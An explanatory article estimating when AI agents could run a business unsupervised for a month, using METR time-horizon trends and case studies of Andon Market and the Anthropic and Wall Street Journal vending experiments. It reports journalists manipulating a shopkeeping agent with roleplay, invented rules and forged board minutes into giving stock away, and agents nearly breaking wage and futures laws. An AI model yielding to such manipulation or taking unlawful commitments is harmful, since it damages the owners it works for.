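# When AI agents could run businesses unsupervised: projected dates under different assumptions

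## The time-horizon trend and how a date is read from it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Running a business for a month is a far longer job than almost any task researchers use to test agents, so forecasters can't yet test for this ability directly and extend a trend instead. The length of software task that the best agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019. Forecasters estimate how long a task running the business amounts to, then use the growth rate to calculate when agents could complete a task of that length.

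The trend is based on measurements by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. At the 50% horizon, the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon, at which it should succeed four times in five, is always shorter.

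### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes just under an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours, and the longest task takes around 30 hours. A program scores every answer, so no human has to judge the work.

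To time each task, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than the others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. METR excludes failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Where no usable timing exists, METR substitutes an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the task lengths in METR's later suite of 228 tasks are such estimates.

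METR times people who, like the agents, have no prior context for the task. Kwa and colleagues found that hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on five real problems from METR's own code as the staff who maintained that code. A two-hour task on METR's scale is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. If someone who has run a shop for ten years does the monthly accounts in an hour, the task would probably be longer than an hour on METR's scale, because a newcomer would need more time.

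The agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail. Human time predicts the results well. Across the models in the 2025 paper, the correlation between a task's average success rate and the logarithm of its human time had a magnitude of 0.91. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post with the paper's title, suggests this is because agents often seem to have the skill for each step but to fail at stringing many steps together.

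To turn passes and fails into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. Because the curve depends on the ratio of h to t, doubling the task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount whether the task goes from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

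METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope as roughly 0.6. With that slope, an agent whose 50% horizon is 10 hours succeeds on about 65% of five-hour tasks and 35% of twenty-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is about the ratio Kwa and colleagues observed. The agent with the longest horizon in their study, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. Requiring a success rate above 80% shortens the horizon further.

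A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent may succeed at some of them every time and fail at others every time. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore turn some failures into successes, but many would remain.

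Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 against their release dates. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, indicating exponential growth. The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. METR has since extended the measurements, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

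### Two misreadings

According to METR's results page, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent spends on it, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an owner could leave an agent alone for ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of the 2025 paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). A long running time doesn't imply a long horizon either. If an agent watches a company's inbox for a month and forwards the complaints, that doesn't show whether it could handle a task that takes a person a day.

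The other misreading is to add up the lengths of separate tasks. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one problem without speaking to one another. METR uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

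A month of running a business is a long task in METR's sense because the decisions depend on each other. For example, a discount in the first week empties the shelves in the second, and restocking them uses up the rent money. The month may also include several hundred customer messages and as many invoices, but most of these jobs are short and separate, so adding up the hours of paid labour doesn't give the length of the task. That length has to be estimated by judgement.

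### The dating formula

Suppose that horizons double every D months. After m months, an agent at the frontier has a 50% horizon of the starting level multiplied by 2 to the power m ÷ D. Setting that equal to the horizon the job requires, and solving for m, gives the wait:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ starting level)

required horizon = hours of task in the business month × reliability factor × domain penalty

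The logarithm to base 2 counts how many times the starting level has to double before it reaches the requirement, and that count is the number of doublings needed. The quantities that go in are these:

- The doubling time is the number of months in which the best agents' time horizon doubles.
- The starting level is the 50% horizon, in hours, from which the projection begins.
- The hours of task in the business month are the length of the month's work as a single METR-style task. One person's working time in a month, a work-month, is about 167 hours, but the task may be shorter or longer than that.
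- The reliability factor depends on the reliability threshold, the probability of success that an owner demands before trusting the agent with the job. It is the number of times by which the 50% horizon must exceed the length of the task for the agent to reach the threshold. For a threshold of 50% it is 1, and for 80% it is about 5 on the curves in the 2025 paper.
- The domain penalty is the factor by which an agent's horizon is shorter in business work than on METR's test tasks. If an agent manages ten-hour software tasks but only two-hour business tasks at the same success rate, the penalty is 5.

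In an example with invented round numbers, the starting level is 10 hours and the doubling time is 4 months. The business month counts as a 40-hour task, with a reliability factor of 2 and a domain penalty of 2. The required horizon is then 40 × 2 × 2 = 160 hours, or 16 times the starting level. The horizon must therefore double four times (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16), which takes 16 months at 4 months per doubling. Counted from 1 December 2026, the date would be 1 April 2028.

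Now change one input at a time.

| Change to the invented example | Required horizon ÷ starting level | Doublings needed | Wait | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 16 months | April 2028 |
| Domain penalty of 4 instead of 2 | 32 | 5 | 20 months | August 2028 |
| Starting level of 5 hours instead of 10 | 32 | 5 | 20 months | August 2028 |
| Domain penalty of 20 instead of 2 | 160 | 7.3 | 29 months | May 2029 |
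| Doubling time of 8 months instead of 4 | 16 | 4 | 32 months | August 2029 |

Multiplying the task hours, the reliability factor or the domain penalty by 2 adds one doubling time to the wait, whatever the other numbers are, because log₂(2x) = log₂(x) + 1. Halving the starting level does the same. A factor of 10 adds 3.3 doubling times and a factor of 100 adds 6.6. The doubling time multiplies the whole count, so making it twice as long makes the wait twice as long. In the table, a tenfold error in the domain penalty changes the wait by 13 months, and a twofold error in the doubling time changes it by 16.

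Kwa and colleagues made the same point with real figures, calculating when an agent would reach a 167-hour horizon if the trend started from the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1. This takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving the starting horizon would delay the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Their calculation is the dating formula with the reliability factor and the domain penalty both set to 1, so it gives the date for an agent that succeeds half the time at month-long software tasks, which is much less capable than an agent to which an owner could hand over a company.

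The doubling time affects the projected date most, and it is also the better measured of the two inputs that METR supplies. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human timings, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic timing error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or just under five months at the invented pace of one doubling every four months. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same proportion shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. These results cover only the trend so far, but the formula also depends on how the trend continues.

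### What has to hold

The formula works only if the trend continues, it carries over to business work, and a month of business can be assigned a length on METR's scale.

METR projects an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, and automated AI research to speed it up. They also noted that an AI able to do everything human experts can do at a given success rate would have an infinite horizon at that rate. For such a system to exist, growth would first have to become faster than exponential.

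Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an observed fact, but they find that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The historical pace therefore includes some easy doublings. It is hard to tell from the same data whether future doublings will be easy or hard, because the task suite has few long tasks. METR (2026) noted in March 2026 that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and in May it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

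A fixed domain penalty allows agents to be much worse at business work than at software, but requires them to improve at the same rate. On a logarithmic chart, the business horizon therefore runs parallel to the software horizon and below it. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, which gives the premise some support. Yet the 2025 tasks left out much of what makes business hard. They involved no dealings with other agents, a single mistake rarely had serious consequences, and the environment mostly stayed the same until the agent acted. If the business horizon in the invented example doubled only every 8 months, the wait would be 32 months instead of 16, even with the same starting penalty.

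The premise about length is the least tested. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people at a month's work would also surpass them at founding startups. But METR's test tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration, according to METR's January note. The note also says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who still gets feedback from a manager or could do that person's job completely independently, because no task in the suite includes a back-and-forth with a human. An agent would get no feedback from a manager in an unsupervised month, meaning a calendar month in which no human corrects, approves or rescues its decisions.

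## What a month of unsupervised business demands

In an unsupervised month, no human may correct, approve or rescue the agent's decisions. Applying this rule to a real shop raises questions. An agent can't carry boxes, so does human help with physical work count as supervision? Many well-run shops lose money in January, so does a loss mean the agent failed? If a company insists on approving every payment, does the month still count when the agent didn't need the check? People who answer these questions differently can disagree about whether an agent has already run the same shop unsupervised for a month.

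### Who may help, and what counts as failure

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, puts AI agents in charge of real shops and vending machines. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers", Fortune (2026) reported, but people still do the physical work. The same division of labour suits a definition of unsupervised business. People may stock shelves, serve customers and sign for parcels on the agent's instructions, as they would for a human manager. They may also tell the agent that the fridge has broken or that a customer is waiting. But they may not approve an order before it goes out, change a price, or warn the agent that it is about to make a mistake.

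Whether advice counts as supervision is harder to decide. Human managers consult accountants, so an agent that decides to hire one and pays the bill from its own budget is still managing the business itself. Unsolicited advice from an overseer counts as supervision, but repairing a broken till at the agent's request is ordinary maintenance.

Insolvency is the clearest failure. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. A loss alone is weaker evidence of failure, because one month's accounts depend on when rent is due and when customers do their Christmas shopping. It should count as failure only if it exceeds a limit the owner set before the month began.

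A breach of the law counts if it exposes the owner to a penalty or a claim. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes two near-breaches in the second phase of the office experiment. The shopkeeping agent, Claudius, offered a member of staff $10 an hour to act as a security officer, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius and a second agent that served as its chief executive were also about to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Any competent manager knows about the minimum wage, but the onion deal is a harsh test because few shopkeepers have heard of that law. The owner would still have been liable for the deal.

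Staff stopped the agents in time in both incidents, but this still counts as a failure under the definition because a human rescued the decision. The agents would have signed the onion contract in one month and settled it in another. An agent could also get through the month by selling off the stock and leaving the suppliers unpaid. The accounts on the last day therefore have to include everything the agent has committed the business to.

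This test requires only that the business survive without help. An agent passes if it keeps an unremarkable shop open, pays the bills and breaks no law. The projected date should be later if the agent must also make a profit, or as much profit as a good human manager would have made.

The kind of business matters too. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told The Wall Street Journal that the company chose a vending machine because it is the simplest real version of a business. An agent could run a rented-out parking space for a month by doing nothing, so a forecast should date when an agent can run a more demanding business. That business should be a small company that already has stock, suppliers and working tools, sells to the public, and would otherwise take at least an hour of a human manager's day. Its customers should include the usual few who try to cheat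 it.

### Ability and permission

The dating formula gives the month in which agents become able to do the job, which may differ from the month in which anyone lets them do it. Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in its San Francisco shop so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). In Anthropic's offices, Claudius had no means of payment, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. Companies may well keep such rules after agents stop needing them. A bank may want a named person to answer for the account, and a court needs someone it can order to pay.

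Owners can also let an agent run a business before it is capable of doing so. Andon Labs gave an agent a shop and a large budget to find out whether it could cope, and any owner willing to take the risk could do the same. The first company to leave an agent entirely alone may therefore fail well before the date the formula gives. A cautious bank may not lend to such a company until years after that date.

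Approval rules also hide evidence. If a human signs off on every order, an observer can't tell in which months the agent needed the check. A company could find out by asking its staff to record each decision they would have overruled, but let it stand.

### Andon Market

The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years, Stan reports, and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. The company told Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

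The run is long enough, since the shop was still in business eight months later, when it featured in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode of 2 December 2026. But the agent changed during that time. Reports from August differ on which model was behind Luna. It was Claude Opus 4.8 according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to Stan. By the time of KQED's episode, the screen on the counter showed the name Claude Fable 5.2.

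Luna seems to make most everyday decisions alone. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from 13 days after the opening, the agent lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals with artists and changes to the staff schedule, and says no human approved them beforehand. It also says it turns to "the Board" when tools break and when it faces strategic uncertainty. Help with strategy, unlike help with a broken checkout, goes beyond maintenance. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and a log of who made each decision would be much stronger.

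The best-documented decision is Luna's dismissal of an employee, which TIME reported in August in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook prescribed a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, but the handbook was no longer in the agent's memory. According to *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), a consultancy's summary of the TIME article, Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training without ever invoking the contract, and had also told employees not to worry about being late. Meanwhile, the shop stayed shut for hours at a time and lost sales, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026).

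Humans then steered the agent towards a decision. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook, and Luna advised a formal warning. The same person told it that the employee had already received several warnings offline, and asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal, and staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Employment Practices Solutions notes that Andon Labs itself called this a leading question, and the lab conceded in its blog post that "we had to remind her to act". Andon Labs later replayed the situation with other models and concluded that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict. That finding concerns only the verdict, whereas Luna's weakness was that it did not raise the matter itself.

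By August the shop had made sales but no profit, and an employee who spoke to Pirate Wires was more worried about that than about the firing. The lack of profit wouldn't disqualify the shop as long as the losses stayed within the budget, but the month of the firing can't count as unsupervised, because humans noticed the problem, framed the question and checked the answer. Some other month since April might qualify, but nothing published so far shows that Luna got through one without asking for strategic help.

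### The newsroom shop

The other case, which was shorter, began in mid-November 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs installed Claudius in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices for an unlocked cabinet and fridge with a payment screen. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three-week run, which began with a balance of $1,000. The reporter Joanna Stern received the deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the contents. In the first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a human also had to approve each purchase. The second version, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could place individual orders of up to $80 without approval and reported to an agent acting as chief executive.

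Claudius resisted pressure while only a few colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and asked it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, which it gave away. The first version lost more than $1,000.

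The second version did better for a while. When a journalist posted forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority, Claudius identified them as probably fraudulent and passed on a warning. After the two agents discussed it further, the chief executive accepted the minutes as genuine, and everything was free again. Andon Labs ended the experiment.

This run wouldn't count as a month of unsupervised business. It was a week short, a human approved the purchases in the first version, and the balance fell below zero, which Anthropic's own instructions define as bankruptcy. The human check was a weak safeguard, since the PlayStation arrived while purchases still needed approval. The run should be discounted somewhat as evidence about agents in general, because both models are more than a year old and Anthropic designed the newsroom run as an adversarial test. Nearly 70 journalists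 were trying to outsmart the shop, which few shops face. Still, the forged minutes resemble the false invoices and fake instructions that real companies receive, and a shop on the open internet would have to survive those.

Agents running a business in Anthropic's own offices did better. In the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded from San Francisco to New York and London. But Anthropic reports that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", partly to stack shelves and partly to get them out of trouble with customers, so a profitable month there would not count as unsupervised.

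### Converting a month into hours of task

The formula needs a number of hours for the month's work, and three conversions are plausible.

The lightest interpretation treats the month as a chain of 30 separate one-hour jobs, one a day, or 30 hours in total. Luna's list of orders and schedule changes supports this, because a stranger with a page of notes could have handled any item on it. But METR would count the chain as a one-hour task done 30 times, so the 30 hours measure workload, not task length. The chain requires a very low failure rate on one-hour jobs. The total can stand in for a task length only if an agent fails at a constant rate per hour of work, which makes 30 one-hour jobs in a row exactly as hard as one 30-hour task. On METR's fitted curve, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so the chain needs a horizon longer than 30 hours.

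The second conversion counts the month as one coherent task of 167 hours, a full-time manager's working month. Kwa and colleagues used the same figure for their month-long software task. The example of the late employee gives a good reason to count the month this way. Any one late arrival is forgivable, and an agent that handles each shift as a separate job will forgive it every time. To see that the employee should be dismissed, the manager has to connect the handbook from April, the attendance record over 23 shifts and the warnings already given.

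However, a manager spends a lot of the month standing behind the counter and waiting for deliveries, so the tasks that depend on one another may take far less than 167 hours. The 167-hour estimate could also be too low, because METR's timings come from newcomers, who would need longer than that to do what an experienced manager does in a month. An agent that has run the shop for some weeks is no longer a newcomer, but only if it remembers what it has learned.

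The third conversion uses the combined monthly hours of five staff, 5 × 167 = 835. It fits a company in which an agent replaces a buyer, a bookkeeper, a marketer, a customer-service clerk and the manager who coordinates them. If each person's decisions depend on everyone else's, the agent takes on a single task that would take one person about 835 hours.

The objection to counting all 835 hours is that five people can do this work in a month because it can be divided. METR's measure concerns labour that has to happen in sequence, and no member of the team does more than 167 hours of that. Several agents could divide the work too. Fortune describes Andon Labs' businesses as having a lead agent, with others below it for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Anthropic found that a separate agent for custom T-shirts and other merchandise worked well, and it credits the clear division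 of roles. So 835 hours is best read as a ceiling, for businesses whose work can't be divided cleanly. It is nearly 28 times the 30-hour figure, or 4.8 doublings.

Only a human's working time counts towards the length of a task. A manager responsible for a shop for a whole month works about 167 of its roughly 730 hours, and the nights and the days spent waiting for a delivery add nothing to the task. Using 730 because an agent never sleeps would overstate the requirement by a factor of 4.4. The 730 figure is close to 835 only by coincidence, since 835 counts the labour of five people.

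Calendar time makes the work harder in one respect, because records pile up. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom agent may have failed because its context window, the text that a model can take into account at once, filled up with instructions and conversations. How much text accumulates depends on how much happens in the shop, though, so a quiet month adds less than a busy week.

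### How often each job in the chain must succeed

Let p be the probability that the agent gets one job right. If the 30 jobs succeed or fail independently, and a single failure spoils the month, the probability of a clean month is p³⁰. For a 50% chance of a clean month, p must be 97.7% (the thirtieth root of 0.5), or one failure in 44 jobs. For an 80% chance, p must be 99.3% (the thirtieth root of 0.8), or one failure in 135. An agent that gets 90% of jobs right, which would be a respectable score on most tests, has a clean month about 4% of the time.

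The number 30 is partly arbitrary, because the same 30 hours could be divided into 300 six-minute jobs. Each job would then have to succeed 99.8% of the time for an even chance that all of them succeed, although six-minute jobs are also easier.

The assumption that failures are independent is the weaker one, because many of the GPT-5 agent's failures in METR's tests were on tasks it failed every time. In the opposite extreme, each business repeats one kind of job every day, and the agent always gets it right in 97.7% of businesses and always gets it wrong in the rest. Its average success rate per job is still 97.7%, but it completes a month without a failure in 97.7% of businesses, instead of the half expected if failures were independent. Real businesses lie between these extremes, because much of their work repeats but new problems keep turning up. When failures cluster this way, an owner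 can learn a lot from a trial week, since a job the agent can't do will probably go wrong in the first few days.

#### When the agent can repair its errors

An agent that catches and repairs a fixed share of its failed jobs before they do damage needs a much lower success rate on the first attempt. For example, a mispriced candle costs the business little if the agent corrects the price within a few hours.

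| Share of failed jobs that the agent repairs in time | Success per job for a 50% chance of a clean month | Success per job for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Half | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| Nine in ten | 77.2% | 92.6% |

Under the assumptions in the last row, a fairly unreliable agent could do the job. Whether agents can repair nine errors in ten depends mostly on whether they notice them. Luna let the lateness go on for weeks. In the onion case, the chief-executive agent cancelled the deal as soon as a human explained the law, so the error was easy to repair once someone had pointed it out.

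Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but granted about eight times as many. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% but refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots, so they often missed the same errors.

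#### When errors accumulate

A single mistake rarely closes a business, so the plain chain, which treats any failed job as fatal, seems too strict for most businesses. If a business can absorb two failed jobs in a month and closes at the third, it needs a success rate of only 91.2% per job for an even chance of surviving the month, and 94.8% for an 80% chance.

An agent's failure rate can also rise during the month as old mistakes and messages clutter its memory. An agent that fails 1% of its jobs throughout has a 74% chance of completing the month without a failure. If its failure rate climbs steadily from 1% on the first day to 5% on the last, that chance drops to 40%. A test that covers only the first week would miss most of the difference.

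#### When early decisions bind later ones

An early mistake can ruin the rest of the month if later jobs depend on earlier ones. If the agent gives away a shop's stock on Monday, it has nothing to sell on Tuesday, however well it handles customers. If the whole month depends on one early decision that the agent gets right 90% of the time, the chance of a good month can't exceed 90%.

Hiring is a decision of this kind. Barmann reports that after the dismissal, Luna moved quickly to fill the vacancy and recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had already missed an interview. A poor hire can't be undone quickly and produces weeks of further work, during which the agent has to remember why it hired the person and what it has told them since. Running a business with many such commitments is closer to one 167-hour task than to 30 one-hour tasks, and a newly opened shop has to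 make more of these commitments than one in its tenth year.

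## How fast the horizon is growing, and from what level

Running a business for a month may be equivalent to a 30-hour task or an 835-hour one. How soon an agent can handle it depends on how long agents' time horizons are now and how fast they are growing. METR has published doubling times of about 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and tenfold at the fastest.

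### Why the doubling times differ

The seven-month doubling time (212 days) comes from Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper, which covers models released from 2019 to March 2025. METR then tested models from the rest of 2025 on the same tasks, and including them shortened the estimated doubling time to 196 days, or 6.4 months.

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 models but left out every model from before 2023, partly because the oldest would have needed large changes to the software that gives a model its tools. The new fit therefore starts in 2023 and has a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

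The doubling time drops from 6.4 months to 4.3 for two reasons. Leaving out the years before 2023 shortens it to 5.4 months on the old tasks. Switching to the new tasks takes off another 1.1 months, and that part is not due to newer models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6. The trend line is steeper because the early values are lower and the later ones are higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so a reasonable change in the choice of tasks can change the doubling time by about a fifth.

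Growth still seems to have sped up, because the doubling time also shrinks when the tasks stay the same. On the old suite, it is 5.4 months for models since 2023 and 3.6 months for those since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025.

| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time (months) | Confidence interval (months) | Growth in a year |
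|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | Original suite | 7.0 | | 3.3-fold |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Original suite | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.3 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original suite | 5.4 | 4.2 to 6.9 | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 suite | 4.3 | 3.5 to 5.3 | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 suite | 2.9 | | 17-fold |
| November 2026 study | Tasks of up to 200 hours | 3.6 | 2.1 to 4.9 | 10-fold |

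METR gave no interval for the 2.9-month figure, which covers the shortest period and so is based on the fewest models. The 4.3-month figure may be slightly too short. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about 0.3 of a doubling, and GPT-4 is 6.5 doublings behind Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the January data, so the correction would lengthen the 4.3 months to about 4.5 at most.

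### The November 2026 study

By spring 2026 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks, the longest of which took a person about 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues responded with a suite whose longest tasks would take a person 200 hours, and used it to test publicly available models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new tasks are more open-ended than the old ones, and the models do worse on the ones that call for judgement. From the results, they estimated that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

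This is consistent with the January figure, since the November interval contains 4.3 months and the January interval contains 3.6. Neither interval contains seven months, so the measurements since 2023 don't support that figure for current growth. A forecaster who still uses it is betting that growth will return to its old pace.

Five doublings of the horizon take 18 months at the central estimate, 10.5 months at the fast end of the interval and 24.5 months at the slow end.

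The human completion times are the weakest part of the design. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of those in the new suite are estimates. That was already true of the long tasks in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A 200-hour task would take a contractor more than a month, and about half of the people METR hired for its longer tasks in 2025 failed at them, so METR would need to hire several contractors to get one usable time.

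Errors in experts' estimates of task length distort the measured doubling time only if the proportional error changes as tasks get longer. Suppose experts are right about ten-hour tasks but estimate 100 hours for tasks that really take 50. An agent whose measured horizon rises from 10 hours to 100 has then actually gone from 10 to 50, which is 2.3 doublings rather than 3.3. If the measured doubling time was 3.6 months, the true one over that stretch was 5.2 months. The error could also run the other way, since people often underestimate long projects, and the true doubling time would then be shorter than 3.6 months.

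The longer suite will also soon be too short to measure agents reliably. METR stopped trusting measurements above 16 hours, a little over half the length of its longest tasks, which took 30 hours. If the same proportion holds for the new suite, measurements will become unreliable at about 107 hours. At the November pace, the horizon would grow from 50 hours to that level in four months.

### Fifty hours as the starting level

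A simple extrapolation of the November trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027. If it does so in early July, the horizon on 1 December 2026, 7.2 months earlier, would be 50 hours, because it doubles every 3.6 months. If it reaches 200 hours at the end of July instead, the horizon on 1 December would be 43 hours, and any projected date would be about three weeks later.

The 50 hours for 1 December comes from the trend, not from a METR measurement, and the actual frontier may be higher or lower. One way to check it is to run the trend backwards from 50 hours at 3.6 months per doubling and compare the result with horizons METR measured on its earlier suite. The first three measurements below come from the January revision. The fourth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR.

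| Model and release | Measured 50% horizon | Interval | Trend value at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 0.8 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 7.5 hours |

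All four trend values fall inside the measured intervals, which is some evidence that 50 hours isn't far off. But the measurements themselves are all higher, at 1.1 to 1.6 times the trend values. If the frontier is still that far above the trend, the starting level should be 55 to 80 hours, and dates based on 50 hours are up to two and a half months too late.

The last row also shows how uncertain a single measurement can be. The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November pace. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally. She explains that METR had very few long tasks and often only guesses at how long they take people, and that it is hard to measure the ability of an agent that scores near the top of a test. METR warned about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

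The more recent evidence comes from the new suite. Faisal cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is 40 hours, only a third of a doubling below 50 hours.

Some forecasters get a much higher estimate by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, into a METR-style horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam reports one such conversion, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. If the 50% horizon is five times as long, as on the 2025 curves, it was about 134 hours that day and would be close to 240 hours by 1 December. Starting from 240 hours instead of 50 would bring every date forward by eight months. But 50 hours, roughly a working week, is the better starting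 point because it comes from tasks of about the right length, while the conversion extrapolates from a relationship fitted on shorter horizons. Naam himself cites the 26.7-hour figure as an example of an estimate that no longer reflects real work.

METR publishes horizons only for public models, once it has an estimate it is confident in, and it doesn't measure every release. Its stored results had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Developers may have stronger agents in-house, but a shop owner can't use those.

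### What the reanalyses change

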